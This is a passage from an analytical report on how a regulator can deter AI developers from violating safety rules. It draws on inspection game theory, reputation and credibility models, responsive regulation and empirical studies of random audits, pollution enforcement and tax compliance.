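Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. If the inspectee complies in that period, the inspector's expected payoff is −p. If the inspectee violates, it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The inspectee is indifferent when −p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3, and the value of the game to the inspector is −1/3. By the same calculation, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

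The inspector mostly waits because an unused inspection deters and a used one doesn't. Once the stock is empty, the inspectee violates for certain.

Von Stengel solved the game for any number of periods n and inspections m, and allowed the inspectee several violations with different rewards. Let r be the loss from a caught violation divided by the gain from an uncaught one, so r = f/b. As long as inspections remain, but fewer than the remaining periods, the inspector should inspect now with probability

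p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × r^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. In Dresher's small case r is 1, so s(2, 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 and s(1, 0) = 1, which gives 1/3 again.

The formula doesn't include how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with, which is convenient because a regulator can't know either number. Von Stengel proved that the rate is independent of these numbers only if the penalty is the same multiple of the gain for every violation. A flat maximum fine would not meet that condition if some violations are worth much more to the inspectee than others.

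He also solved the version with inspector leadership, in which even a caught violation counts as a failure for the inspector. The inspector uses the same probabilities, but the inspectee now complies while any inspections remain and violates only after they run out. The table applies this to a developer that wants to violate once in a year of four quarters, with r = 9 as in the running example.

| Inspections available for the year | Chance of an inspection in the first quarter | Chance that the developer violates during the year |
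|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 0.1% |

Giving the regulator a second inspection cuts the chance of a violation by about 90%, mainly because the regulator will rarely have used both before the last quarter. A regulator with only one inspection does best to save it for the last quarter 77% of the time.

Deterring a developer with a fixed quota takes more inspections than necessary. If the regulator audits exactly once a year, the developer knows it is safe for the rest of the year after the audit, at least for violations that leave no trace. If the regulator instead decides at random each quarter whether to inspect, with a probability just above 10%, it deters the developer completely with about 0.4 inspections a year on average, because a developer that has just been audited faces the same risk next quarter as before. The regulator does need some spare capacity,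 since it will have to inspect the same developer more than once in about 5% of years.

### How quickly an audit has to find a violation

Violations that leave a trace are easier to deter than Dresher's game implies. If a developer skips a required safety test in January, an auditor who reads the records in November can still discover it, and a late fine may deter as well as an early one. But the harm could be beyond repair by then.

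Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus added this problem to the theory of deterrence in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001). They define a critical time within which the inspector must detect illegal activity for the agreement to achieve its purpose. In their model, the inspector makes a fixed number of visits in a reference period, with some false alarms and some missed violations. They look for the conditions under which the inspectee prefers to comply. In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty replaced the deadline with payoffs that change steadily with the time to detection. They found equilibria in which the inspectee complies for certain and others in which it violates for certain.

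For an AI model, the critical time could run from a skipped test to the publication of the model's weights, after which no order can retrieve the copies. Suppose only an audit within that time counts, and the developer complies if the chance of one is at least 10%. The regulator then needs to conduct random audits at an average rate of 0.4 a year if the critical time is three months, 1.2 a year if it is one month, and about five a year if it is one week. Requiring developers to notify the regulator some weeks before release would lengthen the critical time and might be cheaper than auditing more often.

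### Steady audits or crackdowns

A regulator that can't afford a high enough inspection rate for every developer may do better by concentrating its inspections on some of them. Suppose there are six developers like the one in the example, and the regulator can afford a 5% chance of inspecting each one per quarter. At that rate violating is worth 5, so all six violate. If the regulator instead announces a rate just above 10% for three of them and doesn't inspect the others, those three comply, and the inspections cost about the same.

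*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) develops this argument for the police. In its example, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes and the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. If half of each group has brown eyes and the police announce that they will check everyone who does, only the 25 potential offenders without brown eyes commit crimes.

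Concentrating inspections helps when a low rate changes behavior little and a higher rate changes it a lot. If each additional inspection deters less than the one before, an even rate is best. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, one with a high inspection rate and one with a low rate, and that extra resources should enlarge the high-rate group without raising its rate.

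Some criminologists had explained crackdowns as a bluff, in which a show of force leads people to overestimate the risk after the police have left. Lawrence Sherman recommended following publicised crackdowns with secret "backdowns", but warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. It might not work for long on a handful of developers whose lawyers compare experiences. The crackdowns in Eeckhout and colleagues' model work even when nobody misjudges the risk, provided that the people affected know about the higher rate, the police can commit to it, and nobody can easily move into the group with the lower rate.

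The economist Edward Lazear had published a similar idea in 2006, mainly about school tests. A teacher whose test can cover only part of a subject may get students to learn more by telling them which part. Similarly, an AI regulator could announce that this year's audits will concern, say, protection of model weights. But a developer could respond by moving staff from other safety work to security, which amounts to moving into the group with the lower audit rate. Eeckhout and colleagues also point out that under Lazear's scheme the rest of the subject has no chance of being tested, and that a small chance is generally better than none.

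The evidence comes from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003, where police announced the road section and six-hour window of some radar controls but hid the radar. They fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and apparently always carried it out, so they were in effect committed to it. On the two main highways, a driver's chance of passing a radar was about 20–24% in an announced window and 1–2% otherwise. Announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5.0–15.5% on the A10 and 8.0–18.7% on the A14, depending on the statistical model. On a shorter road, the R4, the reduction was 1.9–8.6%.

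These effects are modest, given that the chance of a radar control rose more than tenfold. They show that drivers respond to an announced rate, but not that crackdowns work better than steady enforcement, because the police never tried spreading the same controls evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues offer an indirect test. When the police's yearly allowance of tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, the share of time slots with announced controls rose from 1.2% to 6.2%, while the chance of a radar control within those slots stayed at roughly a quarter. Their theory predicts this pattern, but a simpler explanation also fits. A typical control lasted three hours of a six-hour window and covered one of two directions, so the chance would be a quarter whatever the police were trying to achieve.

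### Announcing the rate without announcing the date

Under inspector leadership, the regulator must make its audit rate public, but it can keep the date of each audit secret. Whether it should do so depends on what the developer could do with a warning.

In Belgium, drivers could avoid an announced control only by taking slow country roads, so most had little reason to try. Drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had better alternatives. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, by Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and colleagues, describes an experiment there in which police stations either rotated sobriety checkpoints among three places or kept them at the best one. Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17% and deaths at night by 25%, while fixed checkpoints made no significant difference. The researchers found clear evidence that drivers learned where the checks were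 and adapted. The police had not officially announced the campaign, and Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* explains that changing places and frequencies made it hard for drivers to work out which routes were free of checks.

Three weeks' notice may be enough for an AI developer to complete missing records, but probably not to carry out a safety evaluation that takes three months. Notice therefore greatly lowers d, the chance that an inspection finds a violation, when the violation is missing records, but barely lowers it when the violation is a skipped evaluation. In the running example, if notice lets the developer hide more than 90% of violations, d falls below 10% and even constant inspection no longer deters them. The notice that EU law requires before a model evaluation is therefore a smaller problem when regulators are testing what a model can do than when they are checking how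 the developer has behaved.

Warning firms of an inspection also affects how large a fine should be. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* models a firm that can spend money on avoiding detection. The best fine is always the maximum when inspections are a surprise, even though avoidance is costly, but it may be lower when they are announced. A larger fine also gives the firm more reason to spend on concealment, and a warning may make that spending more effective.

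### Random inspections of factories in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which a regulator inspected factories more often and at random. The researchers worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could close highly polluting factories, cut off their utilities or force them to install equipment. Of 960 high-polluting plants, they randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and left 479 under the usual regime. According to J-PAL, each treated plant was to have one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The Board's inspectors could not choose which treated plants received the added visits.

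The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but plants only slightly increased their compliance with pollution standards. According to a 2014 working-paper version of the study, the Board cited treated plants for violations more than twice as often but was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. Average emissions did not fall significantly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting, since the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspectors did when they chose which plants to visit. When the Board used its own judgement, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of the Board's choices and simulated other policies. In the simulations, inspections that the Board assigned reduced pollution three times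 as much as the same number of random ones. The Board did this well despite having poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a higher random inspection rate is enough to improve compliance. They are weaker evidence against inspector leadership, which also requires the inspectee to know the rate and fear the penalty. J-PAL mentions letters reminding some plants of the emission limits, but does not mention any announcement of the new inspection rate. And if the Board reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, f was close to zero for everyone else. A plant that loses only its gain when caught will violate at any inspection rate below 100%, so raising the rate from, say, 30% to 70% a quarter would not change its decision.

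Choosing whom to inspect also matters less with six developers than with 960 factories. An AI regulator's discretion is more useful for deciding what to examine, because a whistleblower's report or an incident can point to a particular model or test. Random audits cover the developers and duties the regulator has heard nothing about. A regulator can combine the two by guaranteeing a minimum rate of random audits for every developer and using its remaining inspections where it has the best information, provided that ordinary violations, not only extreme ones, lead to penalties large enough to deter them.

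## When a threat is believed although it is rarely carried out

Audits deter developers only if a penalty follows when the auditor finds a violation. A threatened penalty is credible if the regulator would still find it worth imposing after a developer had defied the threat. Developers can easily believe the threat of a fine, because imposing one takes the regulator little beyond the legal work. A halt order is harder to believe because it also takes the model away from its users, and the regulator might back down to avoid that.

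### A halt that costs more than it saves

Suppose a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a model and tells the developer to fix it or face a halt. If the developer defies this demand, the regulator sees this and then decides whether to order the halt. As in the running example, the developer gains €10 million if it gets away with the violation and loses €90 million if it doesn't. The fault does €20 million of harm if the model stays on the market unfixed. A halt prevents that harm but costs €30 million in lost services, litigation and political conflict.

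| What happens | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| Developer defies, regulator backs down | 10 | −20 |
| Developer defies, regulator halts | −90 | −30 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. A regulator that faces defiance loses 30 by halting and 20 by backing down, so it backs down. The developer can work this out, so it defies. Raising the developer's loss from 90 to 900 would change nothing, because the regulator would still back down.

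If a halt cost 15 instead of 30, the regulator would order one if the developer didn't comply, so the developer would comply and no halt would take place. A regulator that has never ordered a halt may therefore have a threat that works perfectly or one that nobody believes. To tell which, an observer has to check whether developers complied.

A milder measure can work where a severe one fails. Suppose the regulator could instead order the developer to switch off the faulty feature. This would prevent the harm, but the public would lose 5 and the developer would lose 15. The regulator would carry out this threat because the public would lose 20 from the harm, and the developer would rather comply than lose 15.

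In practice a developer can't see the regulator's costs, so it has to guess how likely a halt is. If it puts the chance at r, it complies when r × 90 ≥ (1 − r) × 10, that is, when r is at least 10%. So a developer that is 85% sure the regulator will back down still complies. A harsher sanction lowers this threshold, but it may also make the regulator less willing to act.

### The chain store paradox

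A regulator might order a costly halt to deter the next developer. The economist Reinhard Selten examined this idea using the example of a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. In each town, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which is less profitable. Common sense suggests that it should fight the first competitors to deter the rest.

Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor knows this. A price war in the second-last town therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory, and thought that explaining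 what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

A regulator with ten disputes ahead of it would be in the same position. If everyone knew that a halt would do the regulator more harm than good, all ten developers would defy it, and a halt in the first dispute would confuse the other nine rather than deter them.

### How a little doubt restores the threat

Two papers published together in 1982 showed that fully rational players could still build reputations if their challengers had some doubt about whom they were facing. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let competitors suspect that the chain might prefer to fight. When the model is applied to regulators, a resolute regulator prefers halting to backing down, while a reluctant one has the costs in the table above. The regulator knows its type, but developers see only what it has done so far.

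A resolute regulator always halts, so a regulator that backs down even once proves that it is reluctant. After that, Selten's argument applies and every developer defies it. A reluctant regulator therefore has a reason to halt early on. Halting leaves it 10 worse off than backing down would, but it keeps later developers complying, which is worth 20 each time.

Let x be the probability developers assign to the regulator being resolute, and let k be the probability of a halt at which a developer is indifferent between complying and defying. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a developer complies if x is greater than kⁿ, where n is the number of disputes left, including its own. Since k is less than 1, kⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows. If k is 50%, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the regulator is resolute deters defiance while ten or more disputes remain. With the losses in the table, k is 10%,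 and the same chance deters defiance while four or more remain.

The next table shows how such a reputation weakens. It assumes that a short halt costs the developer only 10, so k is 50%, and that developers initially think there is a 10% chance that the regulator is resolute. The last two rows also assume that the regulator has responded to every earlier act of defiance with a halt.

| Disputes left | Chance that a reluctant regulator would halt | Chance of a halt as the developer sees it | Developer's choice |
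|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% | Complies |
| 4 | 78% | 80% | Complies |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | Defies |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | Either |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | Either |

In a series of twenty disputes, the first seventeen developers comply, so the regulator doesn't have to order a halt. The eighteenth defies it. A reluctant regulator then backs down two times out of three, after which no developer complies. If it halts instead, developers raise their belief that it is resolute from 10% to 25%, and the next one complies half the time. That chance of gaining 20 is just enough to offset the 10 the regulator loses by halting.

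Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with challengers who differ in what they stand to gain. They also calculated how many challenges an incumbent could face if it always fought back. Suppose no challenger will act if it puts the chance of a fight above 25%. If challengers begin with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the incumbent always fights, at most four will ever challenge it, however many there are, and with a one-in-a-million suspicion the limit is nine. The limits are so low because each fight greatly strengthens the suspicion.

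Doubt about what other people know can have the same effect. In one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, the first challenger and the incumbent both know that fighting is unprofitable, and each knows that the other knows it. The challenger still stays out, because the incumbent isn't sure what a second challenger knows and would fight to keep that challenger uncertain. Similarly, a regulator's threat could still work even if every developer's legal department privately knew that the regulator was reluctant to carry it out. A public statement that the regulator would never withdraw a popular model would weaken the threat more, because every developer would then know that the others had heard it.

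### Acting early, and when a reputation runs down

In these models, a regulator has the most reason to act at the start. Milgrom and Roberts show that an incumbent willing to fight when it has few markets left to protect will also fight when it has more. They also expect that if challengers suspect the incumbent might never fight, one with little to lose will test it early. The first developer to openly defy an AI regulator might therefore be one that sells little in the regulator's territory, and the regulator's response would matter far more than the case itself.

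A reputation for toughness is also more useful to a regulator that can use it often. A regulator that deals with six developers every quarter gains far more from looking tough than one that expects a single serious dispute every ten years. The effect disappears if the regulator cares little about future disputes. In Kreps and Wilson's model, with the figures used here, a reluctant regulator backs down at the first challenge if it values the next dispute at less than a third of the present one. An agency head who will leave in a few months might think this way even if the agency as a whole should not, so developers have some reason to wait until the end of a term or the months before an election to defy the regulator.

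Large developers can build reputations too. Kreps and Wilson analysed a challenger that returns again and again and might be stubborn, meaning that it would rather fight than give way. The result resembles a game of chicken in which each side keeps fighting at a loss because the other might give in next time. The two sides are evenly matched when

x = q^(a(1 − k)/k),

where q is the chance that the challenger is stubborn and a is the value of compliance to the regulator divided by the extra cost of a halt, here 20/10 = 2. With k at 50%, a regulator that is 25% likely to be resolute is a match for a developer that is 50% likely to be stubborn. With k at 10%, a regulator that is only 2% likely to be resolute is a match for a developer that is 80% likely to be stubborn. A severe sanction thus gives the regulator a large advantage in a long dispute, provided it has some chance of being willing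 to use it.

These results are more trustworthy the more closely the doubts in the model match those of real developers. Kreps and Wilson admit that they "loaded the deck" by making reputations so easy to shatter. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of such a game by choosing the right small uncertainty. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series of challengers never ends, always fighting and never fighting can both be equilibria. The models therefore show that a threat can be believed without being carried out, but they don't show whether a particular regulator's threat is.

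In real disputes, outsiders also can't easily tell whether a regulator that accepts a developer's promise to fix a fault has backed down or got what it wanted. The EU's system of binding commitments could therefore protect a reluctant regulator's reputation, though it would also make it harder for a resolute regulator to prove its resolve.

### The enforcement pyramid

In reputation games the regulator can only fight or give way. In 1992, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a longer list of responses in their theory of responsive regulation. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, where regulators do most of their work. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator forgives it and moves back down the pyramid.

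The strategy is a form of tit for tat, in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates until the other side cooperates again. The political scientist John Scholz argued in 1984 that this was often the best strategy for a regulator dealing with firms that care only about costs. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, reached the same conclusion by assuming that most firms obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law. He thought the idea was stronger because two opposite views of business led to it.

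Braithwaite suggested that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the more successfully a regulator can rely on persuasion. The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One cluster, which he called "benign big guns", had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. Braithwaite said the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. They may have held back because their powers made everyone cooperate, because the industries had captured them, or because the powers were too drastic to use.

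### Testing the premises

The pyramid assumes that companies have mixed motives, so punishing first would waste the goodwill of those that want to comply, and never punishing would encourage the rest to cheat. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it and the other 75% would obey as long as the government credibly threatened the 5%. Braithwaite relied on interviews and on watching inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, where he met managers who made costly improvements without any real risk of a penalty. This is good evidence that such managers exist, but we can infer little from it about how common they are in an industry racing to release AI models.

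Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, looked for the effect of mixed motives in a 2004 and 2005 survey of 999 large Australian businesses. They sorted 898 of the businesses into three groups by how they saw the country's competition regulator, the ACCC. About 46% saw it as threatening and rather unfair, 35% as unthreatening, and 19% as both strong and fair. Businesses that saw the regulator as threatening did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Seeing it as strong and fair had a more positive influence and also improved attitudes towards compliance.

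The survey supports the theory's claim that firmness works best together with fairness. But Parker and Nielsen found that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. The businesses reported on themselves. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a well-run company might both comply more and have more pleasant dealings with the regulator.

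A second premise of tit for tat is that regulators can follow it. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked firms how the regulator had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. They found little evidence that regulators used tit for tat. Where it was used, there was slight evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. A more conciliatory style, based on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. Tit for tat has therefore had few trials, and the results so far support it only weakly.

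One reason a threat is rarely carried out could be that escalation takes staff. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a government department that was less able to adjust its inspections because it used its staff inflexibly. A regulator whose ten evaluators are all busy with scheduled work can't examine a defiant developer more closely, even if its enforcement policy calls for it.

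Braithwaite's third premise is that the regulator has sanctions at every level. He acknowledged that a severe sanction on its own may be worthless. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever find an offence that justifies it, so its demand to "cooperate or else" has little credibility. The 30-million halt in the example above has the same problem. A regulator with severe sanctions therefore also needs milder ones that it would be willing to use.

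The EU's series of powers over AI models comes fairly close to this design, whereas the American export-control letter imposes a halt and offers no milder step. But a full set of steps solves the problem only if the regulator can enforce the milder ones without relying on a halt. If a developer ignored an order to switch off one feature, and the regulator could respond only with a halt it would never order, the milder order would fail too. Fines help because a court can collect them whether or not the developer cooperates.

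*The "Compliance" Trap*, a 2006 article by Christine Parker, challenges the premise that companies will accept punishment as deserved. She studied the ACCC's campaign against cartels in Australia, where, as Parker and Nielsen recount, anti-competitive agreements had been normal business and were called "orderly marketing". Responsive regulation depends on a shared sense that breaking the rule is wrong. If business leaders and politicians don't have that sense, harsh enforcement looks unfair to them and provokes lobbying to weaken the regulator, while mild enforcement confirms their view that the offence isn't serious. The regulator is trapped because it can't create this moral agreement through punishment.

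AI regulators could easily fall into this trap. Many of their rules are new, and a developer might see an incomplete safety document as a clerical error even if the regulator considers it serious. A regulator would probably meet less resistance if its first severe sanction were for conduct the public already condemns, such as lying to inspectors.

The broadest objection is to the claim that a more violent peak always strengthens the base. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing made nonviolent movements less effective. The article concludes that these findings refute the "benign big gun" as a general theory of social action. They have little direct bearing on AI, because withdrawing a product is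 very different from taking up arms, but they are a reminder that threats can turn people against those who make them.

In *responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists later publications as evidence that the approach works, including Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues' 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. That review found the clearest deterrent effects where agencies combined several kinds of intervention. This is a reason to give a regulator several tools, but it doesn't show that the regulator should use them in the pyramid's order or that the most severe must be very severe.

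### Closer scrutiny for past violators

A regulator can also escalate by inspecting more often. The economist Winston Harrington developed this idea in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why most American factories seemed to comply with pollution rules much of the time, even though regulators seldom inspected them and seldom fined the violators they found. In his model, the regulator rarely inspects firms on an ordinary list and moves those it catches breaking the rules to a watched list, where it inspects more often and fines violators. A watched firm can return to the ordinary list by passing inspections.

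Suppose a developer gains 10 per quarter from a violation and keeps the gain even if it is caught, while the law caps the fine at 15. Each quarter, the regulator has a 20% chance of inspecting an ordinary developer and a 50% chance of inspecting one on its watch list. When it catches an ordinary developer, it only issues a warning, but it adds the developer to the watch list. A developer leaves the list after one clean inspection.

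Even on the watched list, the expected fine is only 7.5 per quarter, which is less than the gain of 10. Under the simple deterrence condition, the developer would therefore always violate. But a developer that always violated would soon be on the watched list for good, earning 2.5 per quarter. It earns more by complying whenever it is watched. It then spends an average of five quarters on the ordinary list, earning 10 in each, and two on the watched list, earning nothing, for an average of about 7.1 per quarter. It complies 29% of the time. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly and fined every violation, the expected fine would be about 4.3 per quarter and the developer would never comply.

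The developer complies to earn a return to lighter scrutiny, so the regulator can increase the pressure, up to a point, by making the return harder. If the developer needs seven clean inspections to get off the watched list, it complies 74% of the time. If it needs eight, returning is no longer worth the effort and it always violates. A regulator that never forgave anyone would lose this pressure altogether, which gives some support to the pyramid's requirement that regulators forgive.

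*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much escalating penalties help the US Environmental Protection Agency enforce air pollution rules. The agency designates repeat offenders as "high priority violators" and imposes higher fines on them. The researchers used data on inspections, violations, fines and investments to model how plants decide when to invest in pollution control, then simulated enforcement that ignored a plant's history. Pollution damage rose by 164% when total fines were held constant. Holding damage constant instead required raising fines by 519%.

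These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on how well the model describes the way plants behave. They still suggest that escalation achieves a great deal that fines alone would achieve only at high cost. An AI regulator could apply the idea with existing powers, for example by examining every release from a developer that had recently concealed a test result and one in five releases from other developers.

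Harrington's approach has a serious drawback for the gravest risks because it tolerates violations by firms on the ordinary list and corrects them later. That may be acceptable for routine pollution or late paperwork. But if a single violation, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, could do irreversible harm, the regulator needs to deter it the first time. The watched list is therefore better suited to documentation, reporting and testing duties.

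### How one penalty changes the behaviour of others

If companies are unsure how tough a regulator is, as the reputation models assume, penalising one company should change how the others behave. Shimshack and Ward (2005) tested this in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, using records of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They compared violations in a state after its regulator had fined a mill with violations at other times.

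Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine reduced the violation rate among a state's mills by about two thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other mills as on the mill that was fined. Studies that looked only at the punished company had therefore missed most of the benefit. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from nonmonetary sanctions, such as warning letters.

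The result is good evidence for a use effect. It also shows that the mills had been uncertain what the regulator would do, since seeing a fine would have taught them nothing if they had all expected one. The lack of an effect from warnings fits poorly with the enforcement pyramid, which relies on warnings to secure much of the compliance. However, the study doesn't show what warnings would have achieved if mills had believed that a fine would reliably follow.

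Publicity can spread the effect further. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency. From 2009 the agency generally issued a press release when an inspection's penalties exceeded a cutoff of about $40,000. Workplaces just above the cutoff had broken the rules about as badly as those just below it, so Johnson could separate the effect of the publicity from that of the penalty.

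After a press release, inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres found 73% fewer violations, and injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Because he compared similar cases on either side of a cutoff, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the study of paper mills. It shows that publicising penalties greatly improved compliance, though employers might have responded because they feared an inspection, bad publicity or both.

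A single case could have an even wider effect among the few leading AI developers than among paper mills or building firms, which hear mainly about nearby cases. But these developers already follow the regulator closely, so they might learn less from a penalty. They would also look at the details of the case, and fining a small firm for missing documents might not persuade a large developer that the regulator would withdraw that developer's leading model.

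Publicity can also make a regulator seem unfair. Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003, used the media to make businesses fear enforcement. Parker and Nielsen report complaints from lawyers that the agency used "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" and brought some cases to get attention. They found that businesses respond best to a regulator they see as both strong and fair. This suggests that regulators should publicise a penalty only after establishing the violation, and should explain what the company did and how it could have avoided the penalty.

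Enforcing in secret loses most of the deterrent benefit. Other developers learn nothing from a confidential halt order, such as a Commerce Department letter, unless the recipient or a journalist reveals it.

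## Evidence from tax audits

Regulators usually inspect the firms they suspect, so inspected firms can look worse than the rest even if inspections improve their behaviour. Tax authorities have often avoided this problem by choosing at random whom to audit, whom to warn and whom to leave alone, sometimes among tens of thousands of people. They also measure compliance in money, so researchers can compare the amount an audit recovers with the amount it adds to later tax payments.

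These experiments mostly measure the use effect and the frequency effect. They provide little evidence about the existence effect, because tax authorities had the power to audit people long before the experiments began.

### What random audits uncover

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of about 42,800 taxpayers, conducted with the Danish tax agency. In 2007 the agency thoroughly audited half of them, without warning them or telling them that the audits were part of a study. It did not examine the other half's returns at all.

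The auditors found that people had concealed only about 1.8% of their total income. Employers, banks and pension funds report about 95% of Danish income directly to the tax agency, and people concealed only 0.3% of that. They concealed 37% of the income that only they reported. The 37% is somewhat inflated, because Kleven and colleagues calculated it as a share of income after subtracting losses and deductions. As a share of positive self-reported income, concealment was about 16%. But none of these figures includes evasion that the auditors missed.

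Self-employed people cheated more than others, but they concealed only 0.9% of the income that a client had also reported. Whether the agency had a second source apparently mattered more than what kind of person was filing the return. The presence and size of self-reported income explained about 17% of the variation in who cheated or made a mistake, while social and economic characteristics, such as church membership and the size of a person's employer, explained about 2%.

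The share of returns that an agency audits is a poor guide to the chance of detection. An employee who leaves out a salary is almost certain to be caught even without an audit, because a computer compares the return with the employer's report.

Even without a second source, people may limit their cheating because a suspicious return attracts attention. Suppose the tax rate is 50% and anyone caught must pay the evaded tax plus an equal penalty. Someone who hides 10,000 kroner with a 5% chance of detection saves 5,000 in tax and has an expected loss of 500, for a net gain of 4,500. If hiding another 1,000 raises the chance of detection to 10%, the saving rises to 5,500 but the expected loss rises to 1,100, so the net gain falls to 4,400. The extra 1,000 would have been worth hiding if the chance had stayed at 5%. Kleven and colleagues use a model of this kind to show that compliance can be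 high even when audits are rare and penalties low.

### Warning taxpayers of an audit

A tax authority can measure the effect of a threat alone by announcing audits before people file their returns. In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers a letter saying it would closely examine their upcoming returns. It compared them with 3,449 similar taxpayers who received no letter. The best-known analysis is *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001), and the department's own is *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996). The table shows Coleman's estimates of how much more state tax the warned taxpayers paid, after allowing for what each group had paid the year before.

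| Group | Difference in tax paid | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Low and middle incomes, as sampled | +$87 | $36 |
| Low and middle incomes, weighted to match the population | +$41 | $24 |
| Most responsive subgroup, about 1% of taxpayers | +$736 | $213 |
| Incomes above $100,000 | −$288 | $2,482 |

The increase of $87 was about 6% of the tax these people paid. It came mainly from people with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax in instalments, and therefore had more opportunity to cheat. They paid $186 more, almost 10% of their tax. Slemrod and colleagues found no statistically significant effect among people without such income. The estimate for the most responsive subgroup is probably too high, because Coleman found that subgroup by searching the data for large effects.

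Some people in this subgroup made extra payments after receiving the letter but before filing, which reduced their risk of a penalty. A tax authority has little reason to object, since it still gets the money.

High earners seem to have responded in the opposite way. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) reported that their declared income fell sharply relative to the control group, and The New Republic gives a 17% fall in reported tax for those with few opportunities to evade. Coleman called the reaction mixed and its net effect on taxes slight. The accounts differ because high earners' incomes vary so much from year to year that the standard error in the table is more than eight times the estimate. A test that gives less weight to extreme incomes did find a negative effect, but couldn't measure its size. There is therefore fairly good evidence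 that high earners paid less, but the amount is unknown.

Blumenthal and colleagues suggested that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If the auditor can't establish exactly what someone owes, the return works like an opening offer, and a low offer may lead to a better settlement. A very low return would normally risk attracting an audit, but this no longer matters once the department has announced that an audit is certain. An AI developer might similarly submit a less thorough safety case if it knew that the regulator would question whatever it submitted.

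### The message or the probability

Minnesota told everyone who got its letter to expect the same examination, so the experiment couldn't show whether a higher chance of an audit deters more than a lower one. The Danish experiment varied the chance. In 2008 the tax agency sent letters to randomly chosen employees, some of whom had been audited the year before. It told one group that it would certainly audit them and another that it would audit half of them. A third group received no letter.

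The Danish tax agency sends taxpayers a return already filled in with information from employers and banks, which they can change. Kleven and colleagues tested whether letters threatening an audit led employees to make changes. About 13.4% of those who received no letter changed their return. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely through changes that increased the tax due. Letters saying that an audit was certain had about twice the effect of letters giving a 50% chance. Employees therefore responded to the probability of an audit as well as to the threat, although the study measured how many people corrected their returns rather than how much money they added.

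The letters had a clearer effect on people the agency had not audited the year before. Kleven and colleagues think the previous audit had already raised the audited group's estimate of the risk. But in Minnesota, people whose previous return the department had corrected did respond to the letter, so earlier enforcement doesn't always make a warning redundant.

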